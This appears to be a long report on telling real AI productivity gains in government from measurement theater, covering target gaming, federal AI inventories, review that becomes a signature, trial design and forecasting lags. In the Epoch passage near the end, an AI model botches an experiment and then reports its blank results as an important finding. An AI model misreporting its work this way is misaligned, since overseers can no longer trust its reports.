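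The American social scientist Donald Campbell added that the pressure damages the work. In one of his examples, police departments were under pressure to solve more burglaries. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Burglars who confessed to the most got the best deals, and the police recorded more solved crimes.

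The best evidence from a large public service comes from England's National Health Service. From 2001 the government rated each hospital and ambulance organization (called a trust) mostly on whether it met waiting-time targets. Managers of low-rated trusts risked being publicly shamed and losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the official results with what inspectors, auditors and patients found.

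| Target | Official result | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The worst trusts rose from about 40% in 1999–2000 to nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to under 8 minutes |
| See emergency patients within 4 hours | 96% in 2004–05 | 77% in a survey of patients |
| End the longest waits for planned treatment | Almost nobody waited over 12 months by March 2003 | Spot checks in 2002 found reporting errors on waiting times at 19 of 41 trusts, 3 of them deliberate |
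| Give new eye patients an appointment in time | One large hospital met the target | It had cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years |

The eye clinic is the clearest case of Campbell's law, because the hospital met the target by neglecting patients the target didn't cover. Hospitals also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured emergency waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours.

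Even so, the targets probably did some good. The share of patients who said they were seen within four hours rose from 69% to 77% in two years. In March 2003, almost no patients on England's waiting list had waited more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings or comparable threats to managers. But Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

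### What agencies have to show about AI

The US government's main instructions to its agencies on using AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also called memorandum M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. The memo gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 270 days to write a policy on generative AI. The largest agencies had 180 days to publish an AI strategy. The memo ends with a table of eleven required actions, none of which requires a measured saving or a better service.

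Each agency has to assess its "AI maturity" in its strategy. OMB defines this as the agency's capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly and to manage the risks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies will use these assessments to track their progress. Maturity covers data, computing, staff skills and oversight. Investing in these areas should raise the return on AI tools, but an agency could score well on all of them and still take as long as before to decide a claim.

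Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, a requirement that began in President Trump's first term (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields that agencies may have to fill in. One is for the "expected benefits and positive outcomes" of each use, but none is for measured benefits, even if the tool has been running for years.

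The number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including first drafts, meeting summaries and code. A drafting assistant that 50,000 officials use every day can therefore count as one entry, the same as a pilot with six users. If OMB added or removed a common-use category, the count would change even if agencies used AI exactly as before.

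The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their inventories of AI uses. In 2025 it reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Much of that rise must be real, given how quickly the technology spread, but more thorough reporting would also have raised the count.

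The 2025 Spending Review required British departments to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. They can't meet this financial target by counting licences, but they have some freedom over what to call an efficiency. A department can report a large gain by valuing a saving of 26 minutes a day per official at their hourly pay, even if its spending stays the same.

In 2007 the National Audit Office examined £13.3 billion a year of efficiency gains that departments had reported under an earlier savings programme, and judged that only about a quarter fairly represented gains. About half were probably gains but had measurement problems, and the rest were unproven or might be substantially wrong. Evidence for gains from AI may be harder to assemble. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had no systematic way to collect and share what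 it learned from AI pilots.

### How a measure drifts

Agencies can also produce misleading figures without altering records, most commonly by giving the tool the easy cases. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. Staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

An invented licensing office shows how far this can distort an estimate. Each month it decides 600 simple renewals, at 30 minutes each, and 400 difficult applications, at 120 minutes each. The office gives the renewals to staff with an AI tool, who finish them in 25 minutes. It can now report that cases handled with AI take 79% less time than cases handled without it, 25 minutes compared with 120. But its total working time has fallen by less than 5%, from 1,100 hours a month to 1,050. The same problem affected the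 US figures on high blood pressure claims.

Changing a definition can have an even larger effect. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported a sharp fall in how long callers to its national phone line waited for an answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others disputed the figures. The agency's average counted people who accepted a callback as having waited no time, however long the agency took to call them back. In June it had also removed several measures of service, including current phone waits, from its website.

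Suppose that 100 people call. Forty stay on the line for 20 minutes, and 60 accept a callback, which comes after 90 minutes. If callbacks count as zero, the average wait is 8 minutes. If they count in full, it is 62 minutes. Neither average is quite right, because people still have to wait for a callback but can do other things in the meantime, which most would prefer to holding. The agency could have settled most of the dispute by publishing the two waits separately, along with the share of callers who never reached anyone. That share matters more when an AI agent answers the telephone, because in a call log, someone who gives up and hangs up can look the same as someone who got an answer.

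An agency's own work can also shrink because someone else is doing it. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes how Indiana modernized its applications for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Applicants had previously met a caseworker. Under the new system, they entered their own details online or by telephone, faxed their documents and spoke to newly hired call-centre staff, who had too little experience to handle complicated cases and too many documents to index. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes.

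An evaluation that measured only interview time would have shown a large saving in Indiana, and the extra denials could have looked like tighter control of spending. The institute warns of similar effects from AI and cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. The survey is much weaker evidence than the Indiana case, because almost any tool would add work to some part of a job.

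Longer documents can also be mistaken for more output. Magesh and colleagues cite research in which AI-written medical notes were longer than doctors' own and often better, but were prone to factual errors and did not clearly save time. A hospital that counted pages or completed fields would have recorded an improvement. The extra length helps if the next doctor needs the detail. Otherwise, it takes up every later reader's time, which a study of the note's writer won't measure.

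### When human review becomes a signature

Most rules on AI in government rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Under M-25-21, an agency must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing, human oversight, an appeal route and an impact assessment. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

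An official's signature on a decision shows who is responsible for it, but not how carefully they checked it. Suppose a tool drafts 200 decisions a day and one official has to approve them all in seven hours, which leaves about two minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, the official can properly check only 28 a day, but the agency's records will still show 200 human reviews. Incorrect suggestions can also mislead officials. The Los Angeles caseworkers did much worse on easy questions when they saw an incorrect suggestion than when they had no help.

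Michigan's fraud detection system is the clearest case of safeguards that existed only on paper. In one known fault, the system could take the wages employers reported each quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first month of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming benefits. The system sent the person a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Magesh and colleagues report that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

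The law let the accused claimants appeal, but Michigan's agency sent many of its notices to online accounts that claimants had stopped using. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. For high-impact uses, OMB's federal inventory has a multiple-choice question on whether there is an established appeal process. Michigan's agency could have truthfully answered yes if the inventory had covered it.

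Many of the state's fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved. In 2017 the state completed a fuller review, which found that 85% of about 40,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which an employee had played some part. Employees probably caught some errors, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases.

### The case for counting and paperwork

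Adoption counts are reasonable early indicators, especially when they are low. If hardly anyone opens a tool, it can't be doing much, and managers can find that out within weeks. Nava learned more from the decline in use of its chatbot than from its inconclusive survey of caseworkers. High use is weaker evidence because staff may be using the tool to meet a target or because they like it, without working any faster. An agency that is paying for training and better data may have only adoption counts to report in the first year, and it would be unreasonable to accuse it of faking progress.

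Paperwork can protect people's rights. If Michigan had compared its system's findings with a few hundred old cases that staff had investigated properly, it would very likely have discovered the errors before anyone paid a fine. For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires agencies to test before deployment and to state the expected benefit compared with their existing process. They can support that claim with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a paragraph of description may be enough. Small pilots are exempt from most of these precautions, and a chief AI officer can waive them. Doing these steps seriously takes time, which lowers measured productivity.

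For its inventory, OMB requires agencies to list the uses they have retired in the past year, which gives outsiders a way to find tools that failed. It also bars agencies from leaving a use out of the public version to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

Activities that look like ritual can also build skill. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent". People who publicly commit to a programme often work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. An official who attends a dull AI course to satisfy a training target may still learn to spot an invented reference. Pritchett and colleagues are more pessimistic, because an organization that already gets credit for its appearance has less reason to learn. Both views could be right about different agencies, depending on whether anyone later asks for results.

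Targets can work, and governments can repair bad ones. By 2002, hospital waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, although funding and goals were broadly similar, according to LSE's *Improving public services*. LSE, where Bevan worked, says his later research found that strong incentives brought both better reported performance and more gaming. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that a review team eventually redesigned the ambulance target around patients' needs, judging the response by when the right vehicle arrives. This removed one way to meet the target without helping the patient. An agency that counts AI-assisted cases could similarly count only those that nobody had to reopen.

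### Telling theater from a gain

Each of these failures suggests something that an outsider could look for in an AI programme.

| Case | Points to theater | Points to a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Indian schools | Licences and training increase, but the time taken to decide a case does not change | Offices that use the tool more become faster than they were, and others don't |
| English emergency departments | Claimants report a much smaller improvement than the agency does | The two accounts roughly agree |
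| English ambulances | Cases bunch just inside a deadline, with few just outside it | Cases well inside and well outside the deadline also get faster |
| The eye clinic | Work without a target, such as correcting old errors, slows down | It keeps its usual pace |
| Social Security telephones | The improvement disappears under the old definition | It survives under both definitions |
| Indiana's applications | Applicants, call centres or tribunals spend more time on each claim | Everyone's time, added together, falls |
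| Michigan's fraud findings | Reviewers approve nearly everything, including errors that an auditor has planted | They catch most of the planted errors |

None of these signs is decisive. Claimants may not notice a modest gain, and offices that were already improving may use a tool more. Staff can also finish many cases just before a deadline because they sensibly deal with the most urgent ones first. The planted errors are the most direct test, because a careful reviewer with an excellent tool and one who signs everything can have the same approval rate.

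Goodhart's law applies to these signs too, so agencies would learn to satisfy them if a ministry made them targets. In England, much of the evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly, from particular inquiries or anecdotes, because the bodies being rated supplied much of the data and few people checked it. Agencies would find it much harder to prepare for an auditor who chose agencies and files at random, without notice, than for an annual return with a published list of questions.

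## How an agency can test for a real gain

An agency that has not yet handed out its licences can choose who gets them first, which gives it the comparison group that the probation service lacks. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* has detailed advice on how to do this. It applies the principles of the Magenta Book, the Treasury's evaluation handbook, which the government revised in May 2026.

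This example uses another invented benefits office, with 120 caseworkers in 12 teams of ten. Each caseworker decides about ten claims a week, and an average claim takes three hours of staff time. The managers want to buy a tool that drafts decision letters, and they want to know whether it cuts staff time per claim by at least 5%, or nine minutes.

### Before the tool arrives

Before anyone has the tool, the office needs a baseline record of how long claims take and how often decisions are wrong. Many offices don't have one. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in December 2025 that the civil service has no standard policy on recording time, although its systems can record it. The National Audit Office had already concluded in *Improving government's productivity through better cost information* (2025) that a lack of reliable cost data makes improvements harder to identify.

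The government's guidance on AI warns that a tool can affect the baseline before it arrives. For example, caseworkers who know a drafting tool is coming may put off their hardest letters. The guidance also advises evaluators to write down exactly what business as usual involves. If a third of the caseworkers already paste their notes into a free chatbot, the test will compare the official tool with that habit, so a small difference won't mean that AI does little.

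Next, the office writes and publishes its plan. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026), an annex to the Magenta Book, recommends that departments register every evaluation, date-stamp the plan before collecting data and, where proportionate, publish it. The plan should name one main measure, here the staff minutes per claim. If the office tracked 12 unrelated measures of a useless tool, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A published plan also protects analysts from pressure to change their method after an unwelcome result. They can still change it for good reasons if they record what they changed and why.

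The plan should also set out what the managers will do with the result. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests that audit committees ask how an agency will decide to stop, scale up or redesign a pilot. The benefits office could commit to keeping the tool if claims take less time and errors don't rise, and to changing its procedures if staff write letters faster but claims take as long as before.

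The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) distinguishes benefits management, which means defining, measuring and realizing the benefits a project should bring, from evaluation, which establishes whether the project caused them. Multiplying the number of probation meetings by ten minutes is, at best, benefits management. The National Audit Office's case study of the probation tool sets out five steps, from identifying an opportunity to embedding the improvement, but none of their headings mentions a comparison group.

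### Giving the tool to teams in random order

An agency can randomize access to a digital tool more easily than access to a new building because it controls who can log in. According to the government's guidance, an agency can randomize who gets the tool, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Random timing suits most offices because everyone eventually gets the tool and a rollout takes months anyway.

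In the benefits office, nobody has the tool for the first five weeks. The managers then choose three teams at random to start using it, and add three more every five weeks until the last three start in week 21. The test ends in week 25. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial because a chart of who has the tool looks like a staircase. Analysts can compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting, and each team with its own earlier record. A surge of claims in January would slow both groups, and if an unusually fast team went first, its earlier record would show that it was already fast.

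Drawing teams instead of individuals avoids comparing colleagues who sit together and share tips and drafts, which would blur the comparison. It also lets a manager change procedures for a whole team at once, so the test includes some of the gains that depend on reorganizing the work. But 12 teams give the office much less information than 120 separate people would.

The analysts also have to decide which claims count as "with the tool". A safe rule is to count a claim if the team had the tool on the day the evidence for the claim was complete, because a drafting tool can't change that date. The rule should apply even if the caseworker never opened the tool, since leaving those claims out would limit the tool group to caseworkers keen enough to use it. The analysts should also wait for slow claims to close before calculating any results. Quick claims finish first, and in a staggered rollout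 the latest claims are mostly ones with the tool, so an early count would make the tool look better than it is.

### What to measure

| Measure | Source | When the office knows |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the letter | Case software | The same week |
| Staff minutes per claim, for everyone who handles it | Case software | When the claim closes |
| Claims decided per paid hour | Payroll and case records | Monthly |
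| Errors in decisions and letters | Outside reviewers, from a random sample | Within weeks |
| Appeals and reopened claims | Tribunal and case records | Six months after each decision |
| Licences, training and technical support | Invoices and time records | By the end of the test |

The first two measures can differ widely. If the tool saves 20 minutes on the letter but the official who signs it spends 11 more minutes checking it, the claim takes only nine minutes less. The third measure shows whether the office used those nine minutes to make more decisions.

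One of the government's invented case studies shows why the third measure matters. Civil servants with a language model spend 3 hours 15 minutes on each briefing note for ministers, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes for colleagues without one. Each person in both groups produces about five notes during the test, so those with the tool save about eight hours each. The invented evaluators then estimate how much time the tool could save across the whole civil service, warning that the result may not hold at scale. But output per person is the same in both groups. Ministers may not want more briefing notes, in which case any gain would have to come from other work done in the eight hours saved, and nobody in the example checks for that.

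The case study handles quality better. An independent expert scores a random selection of the notes without being told which ones involved AI, and the two groups score 80% and 81%. A line manager also scores them, but may know who had the tool. The guidance suggests using several reviewers and averaging their scores. The benefits office could also remove any formatting typical of the tool and ask reviewers to guess which letters it drafted. If they guess right much more than half the time, the test isn't blind. Reviewers also need the claim file, since a well-written letter can get the claimant's earnings wrong.

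The benefits office should count successful appeals per thousand claims decided, because the share of rejected applicants who win on appeal can hide a rise in wrongful rejections. In another of the government's case studies, grant officers use AI to flag possible fraud. Two groups of officers, one with the tool and one without, each assess about 20,000 applications. The group with the tool rejects 10% and the other rejects 5%, and the share of rejected applicants who win on appeal is the same in both. The case study takes this as a sign that the tool did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications, but the figures suggest that it did. If 5% of rejected applicants win their appeals, 50 out of 1,000 win without the tool and 100 out of 2,000 win with it. The office should also give every claim the same six months in which to attract an appeal. Because many people who are wrongly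 rejected never appeal, the guidance also suggests having a separate group recheck a sample of decisions.

A test large enough to measure time savings may be too small to detect harm. If an appeal takes eight hours, a rise in the appeal rate from 5% to 6% adds an average of 4.8 minutes per claim, which cancels more than half of a nine-minute saving. Detecting that rise reliably takes about 8,200 claims in each group, before allowing for differences between caseworkers.

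An agency has to count the extra work a tool creates outside the teams in the test. The National Audit Office advises audit committees to ask how a pilot affects surrounding work that it doesn't directly involve. In a benefits office, for example, call centre staff might have to explain the new letters.

### How many claims the test needs

Claims vary a great deal. Suppose the standard deviation of staff time is 60% of the mean, or 108 minutes around an average of 180. A nine-minute fall is hard to see against that. The office uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power). The number of claims needed in each of two equal groups is then

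n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the power. The last bracket is 60% ÷ 5%, or 12, so n is about 2,260 claims in each group. The office decides 1,200 claims a week, so it could collect enough for both groups in four weeks. Detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many claims.

This formula assumes that claims are independent, but a slow caseworker tends to be slow on every claim. If claims handled by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, and each person handles 50, the office has to multiply the sample by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.9. It then needs about 13,300 claims per group, from about 267 caseworkers. That is more than 530 caseworkers in total, and the office has 120. Running the test for longer hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number of claims from each person,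 the office would still need 226 caseworkers per group.

The office can get round this by comparing caseworkers with themselves.

| Design | Claims per caseworker | Caseworkers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, no baseline | 50 | 533 |
| Two groups, with a baseline for each caseworker | 50 before and 50 during the test | 150 |
| Crossover, in which everyone works with and without the tool | 25 with and 25 without | 82 |

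The last two rows are based on the assumptions that people who are slow now will be just as slow next month and that the tool helps everyone about equally. Even so, the benefit of a baseline is very large for five weeks of record-keeping.

The staggered rollout also gives each team its own baseline, and covers 30,000 claims. A standard calculation suggests that it could detect a fall as small as about 4%. If each team's pace drifted by about 3% from one period to the next, perhaps because of sick leave or a new manager, the smallest detectable fall would be between 5% and 6%. Collecting more claims from the same teams wouldn't remove that drift, but adding teams from another office would help.

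A crossover, the design used in Colorado, needs the fewest people, and the government's guidance suggests it for small offices. In the guidance's example, 12 grant officers are assigned at random each day, for 20 working days, to work with or without the AI system. This works for frequent, quick decisions. But if each person handled only two benefit claims a day, the same test would cover 240 claims with the system and 240 without, and would reliably detect only a fall of about 15% or more.

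The guidance mentions that switching back and forth may confuse staff, who might behave differently if they used one method all the time. Learning is a more serious problem, because caseworkers can reuse phrases from the tool's letters on days when they don't have it. If the tool saves nine minutes a claim and staff still save three without it, the trial will record a saving of six. The American support staff kept some of their improvement during a software failure, which suggests that this can happen. Staff who like a tool may also resent giving it up every other day.

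Shared queues cause an error in the other direction. If one official signs every letter, faster drafting fills that official's queue, and unaided claims wait behind the aided ones for longer than they would if no one used the tool. This makes the tool seem to shorten waiting times. An office that wants to measure waiting should compare teams that have their own decision-makers.

An office that has already given the tool to everyone can still randomize encouragement to use it, but it will need many more claims than if it had randomized access before the rollout. Suppose a training session raises the share of claims on which staff use the tool from 40% to 60%. If the tool saves 5% on each claim where staff use it, the training will lower the average by only about 1%. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many claims.

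### Tools that change every few months

Many officials object that a trial is out of date before it ends. In the Australian Copilot trial, the Digital Transformation Agency listed frequent product releases as a limitation because agencies were using different versions. The UK government's guidance on AI, an annex to its Magenta Book, makes stability one of the conditions for a randomized trial. Another annex, *Test and Learn* (2026), reserves formal evaluation for interventions that are stable and well defined. Read strictly, this guidance could postpone the trial of a commercial AI tool indefinitely.

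An office pays for a subscription to a tool that improves over time, so a trial should compare having the current version, whatever it is that month, with not having the tool. The trial can do this while the software changes, provided that every team using the tool gets each update at the same time and the office records the version. Trials can also be fairly quick. Some take only a few months, according to UK government guidance, and *Test and learn* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, describes the use of "rapid, affordable nimble trials" to evaluate a national tutoring programme.

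After the rollout, the office can keep measuring the tool's effect with a holdout. The case software withholds the tool from a random 10% of claims, or 120 a week in this office, and caseworkers write those letters themselves. Because each caseworker handles both kinds of claim, the office would have enough data to detect a 5% difference about every ten weeks, and a difference of about 2% after a year. If the tool does save nine minutes a claim, the holdout adds 18 hours of staff work a week, about half of one full-time job.

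A holdout also protects the comparison against changes outside the office. The National Audit Office warns that AI may bring agencies more applications, including repeat and poor-quality ones. If claimants start sending longer letters, the tool would look worse compared with last year's baseline, but not compared with the holdout claims, which would come with longer letters too.

Each time a new version of the tool arrives, the office can randomly assign claims to the old or new version, half to each. This may be too slow to be useful, because two versions probably differ by less than the tool differs from no tool. Detecting a 2.5% difference would take over three months, and by then another version may have replaced both. A quicker method is to run both versions on a few hundred old claims and have reviewers compare the letters without knowing which version wrote them. This can't show whether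 the new version saves time, but it can help the office catch a bad update before adopting it.

Holdouts become less informative over time. Caseworkers who write one letter in ten by hand get out of practice, so the tool's measured advantage grows partly because they have become slower without it. If the office has redesigned its procedures around the tool, claims handled without it no longer show how the office used to work. The original staggered rollout is the only record of the old procedures, which is a good reason to do it properly.

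Some tools aren't ready for these tests. J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials on poverty, recommends matching the evaluation to the product's stage. The first of the four levels in its *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* tests only whether the model behaves as intended. The National Audit Office also thinks it is a mistake to judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology. Both points are fair for an agency building something new, but they are a weak reason to skip the tests when an agency is buying a commercial drafting tool for thousands of staff.

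### What a licence has to earn

A manager could reasonably ask whether such a cheap tool needs this much testing. The Government Digital Service's figure of 26 minutes saved a day comes to 8.7 hours over 20 working days, worth £260 at £30 an hour. Microsoft currently lists Microsoft 365 Copilot in the UK at £23.10 per user per month, paid yearly, excluding VAT and extra charges for some advanced features. The licence therefore pays for itself if staff put about 9% of the saved time, a little over two minutes a day, to good use.

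The conclusion holds under less generous assumptions. A day's training costs about £222 in staff time. Spread over the first year, that cost raises the break-even share to 16%. If the real saving is the 1.3 hours a week on email that Dillon and colleagues found in Microsoft's logs, the time is worth £156 a month, and the break-even share is 15% without training or 27% with it.

That is a good reason to buy some licences without waiting for a trial, but it is very little evidence of how well the tool works, because a licence has to save so little time to cover its cost. The office would recover the cost if 91% of the saved time went into longer emails. The £260 does not reduce spending, which rises by £277 a year for each licence. The National Audit Office concludes that neither governments nor companies have yet turned promised productivity gains into substantial savings. Its short article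 *Delivering more productive public services*, by its director of public sector productivity, treats AI as no substitute for clear objectives and reliable data.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the tool led to one extra eight-hour appeal per caseworker per month, that appeal would cost £240, nearly all of the estimated benefit. The licence price matters little by comparison, so counting appeals would be more useful to the office than negotiating a discount.

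Most of the danger comes from planning as if the whole saving were real. Saving 120 caseworkers 26 minutes a day each is equivalent to about seven full-time jobs. If the finance ministry removes seven posts from next year's budget but staff put only 9% of the saved time to use, the office will be more than six people short, even though the licences will have paid for themselves.

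## How delays in measurement distort forecasts of AI's economic effect

If a finance ministry cuts seven posts because it overestimated the time AI saves, it leaves one office short of staff. A similar mistake in a national forecast affects the whole budget, because expected tax revenue depends on forecast productivity growth. Forecasters who want to include AI have to rely on past evidence, which can be several years old because of measurement lag, the delay between a change in how work is done and its appearance in evidence or statistics.

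Three kinds of lag delay measurement. Statistical lag comes from the time statisticians take to publish and correct their figures, and from output they never count. Investment lag is the time between paying to adapt to a technology and benefiting from it. Evaluation lag is the time between testing a tool and publishing the results, during which the tool may change.

### Late, revised and missing figures

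The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour productivity about five weeks after each quarter ends. On 6 August 2026 it reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming had risen at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter, according to Newsroom America. By 5 November the second-quarter figure had been revised to 2.1%, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). If sustained for ten years, the August rate would raise output per hour by 15% and the November rate by 23%.

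Total factor productivity takes longer to estimate because it also requires data on capital. The Bureau published its 2025 figures by industry in November 2026, in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*. In Britain, the ONS has already revised its estimate of 2025 public service productivity growth twice, and the estimate still leaves out changes in quality.

Revisions eventually correct late figures but don't add output that nobody counts. Some economists have blamed slow productivity growth on uncounted benefits from free digital services. In 2017, Syverson found that such omissions matter but are probably too small to explain the slowdown.

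### The productivity J-curve

Investment lag can distort figures even when statisticians have all their data on time. Suppose an office with a fixed number of staff produces 100 units of output a year. It buys an AI tool, spends part of the next year redesigning its procedures, and uses the new ones from the third year on.

| Year | What the staff do | Output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
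| 1 | Ordinary work | 100 | |
| 2 | Ordinary work and redesign | 95 | −5% |
| 3 | Work with the new procedures | 110 | +15.8% |
| 4 | Work with the new procedures | 110 | 0% |

The lasting gain is 10%, but output does not grow by 10% in any single year. An evaluator who stops after the second year will conclude that the tool did harm. A forecaster who extrapolates from the third year's growth alone will expect output to rise by 55% over three years.

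*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this pattern formally. Under this model, the office's staff produce 95 units of ordinary work in the second year, plus a set of new procedures. The procedures are an asset, like a new building, but the accounts leave them out. If they are worth 5 units, true output is still 100. From the third year on, the procedures help to produce output, but the accounts don't list them as an input, so part of the return on the redesign looks like pure efficiency. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. The error disappears once the stock of uncounted assets stops growing faster than everything else, even if organizations keep investing in them.

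Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of these assets. For example, if firms that own an extra $1 million of computers are worth an extra $3 million, the researchers treat the other $2 million as training, procedures and other intangible capital that came with the computers. After adjusting for the intangible capital tied to software and hardware, they found that US total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, according to the paper's abstract. They judged the effect of AI-related investment at the time to be "small but growing".

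A weakness of the method for AI is that share prices also reflect market power and investors' enthusiasm. If investors overpaid for AI companies, the method would count the excess as hidden productive capital. The results also leave most of the earlier slowdown unexplained. The gap between the adjusted and official measures widened by about 4% in the thirteen years after 2004, or 0.3 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points. Uncounted investment was already adding to true growth before 2004, so it explains less than 0.3 points of the slowdown.

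A J-curve in a public agency may not show up in measured output. Where statisticians value output at cost, the office in the table would have a measured output of 100 in all four years if its spending stayed the same.

### Trials of tools that have since changed

The Department for Work and Pensions published its Copilot evaluation in January 2026. Staff had used the tool from October 2024 to March 2025, so the evidence was ten months old when it appeared. Other studies took at least as long to be published.

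| Study | AI that staff used | Period of use | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US support staff | Assistant built on GPT-3 | 2020 to 2021 | 2023 as a draft, 2025 in final form |
| Irish central bank | GPT-4o | 2024 | 2025 |
| Alibaba's supervised agent | An agent from 2024 | August 2024 | 2026 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Microsoft 365 Copilot | October 2024 to March 2025 | January 2026 |
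| Los Angeles caseworkers | Suggestions from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | May to July 2025 | 2026 |

The evidence is old and covers a narrow range of AI tools. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that most experiments have used GPT-based models or specialized applications, and few have tested other leading models such as Claude or Gemini.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* illustrates how quickly results go out of date. The center gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, graphic design and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. When it released the test, the best agent did as well as the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The center also gave the newer models better supporting software, so not all of the rise comes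 from better models. In November 2026, a reader commenting on an article about automation still quoted 2.5% as the best score.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, which is closer to office work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standard they expect of an employee. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work or sent it back for revision.

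The mistakes resembled those of a careless new recruit. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those blank results as an important finding about the models' abilities. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The second round came about a month after the first, and by then newer versions of both October leaders were already available. The Department for Work and Pensions took ten months after its trial to publish the results.

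A model that scores 65% on a test can save officials very little time, while one that scores somewhat higher can save a great deal. Suppose an official takes an hour to write a briefing. With a poor AI draft, the official spends 10 minutes reading and 40 minutes correcting it, which saves 10 minutes. Once the drafts are good enough to send, the official spends only the 10 minutes reading and saves 50. An accurate trial of the earlier model would have found a small gain, and a forecaster who projected that gain in a straight line would have missed the jump. Hong and colleagues, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that models can do also makes later average scores lower than they would otherwise be.

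Epoch's employees are researchers, so the scores don't transfer directly to benefits decisions, where an official still has to read the file before signing.

### How economists build a forecast

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy multiply a few numbers together. The method comes from Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that a small efficiency gain in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity in proportion to that part's share of the whole. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares two teams' forecasts, writes the calculation as

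gain in total factor productivity ≈ s × φ × L × π

Here s is the share of tasks, weighted by wages, that AI could do, and φ is the share of those tasks for which using it is worth the cost. L is labour's share of the tasks' cost, and π is the proportion of labour cost that AI saves. The same kind of multiplication gives a caseworker's weekly saving, with one person's week in place of the nation's wage bill.

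The best-known low forecast is from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He took s to be 19.9% and φ to be 23%, so AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. He put the saving in labour cost at 27% and labour's share at about 53.5%, so the total cost of the affected tasks falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He then reduced this to 0.53% because he expected smaller savings on harder tasks than on those in early experiments, which were easy to learn and had a clear measure of success.

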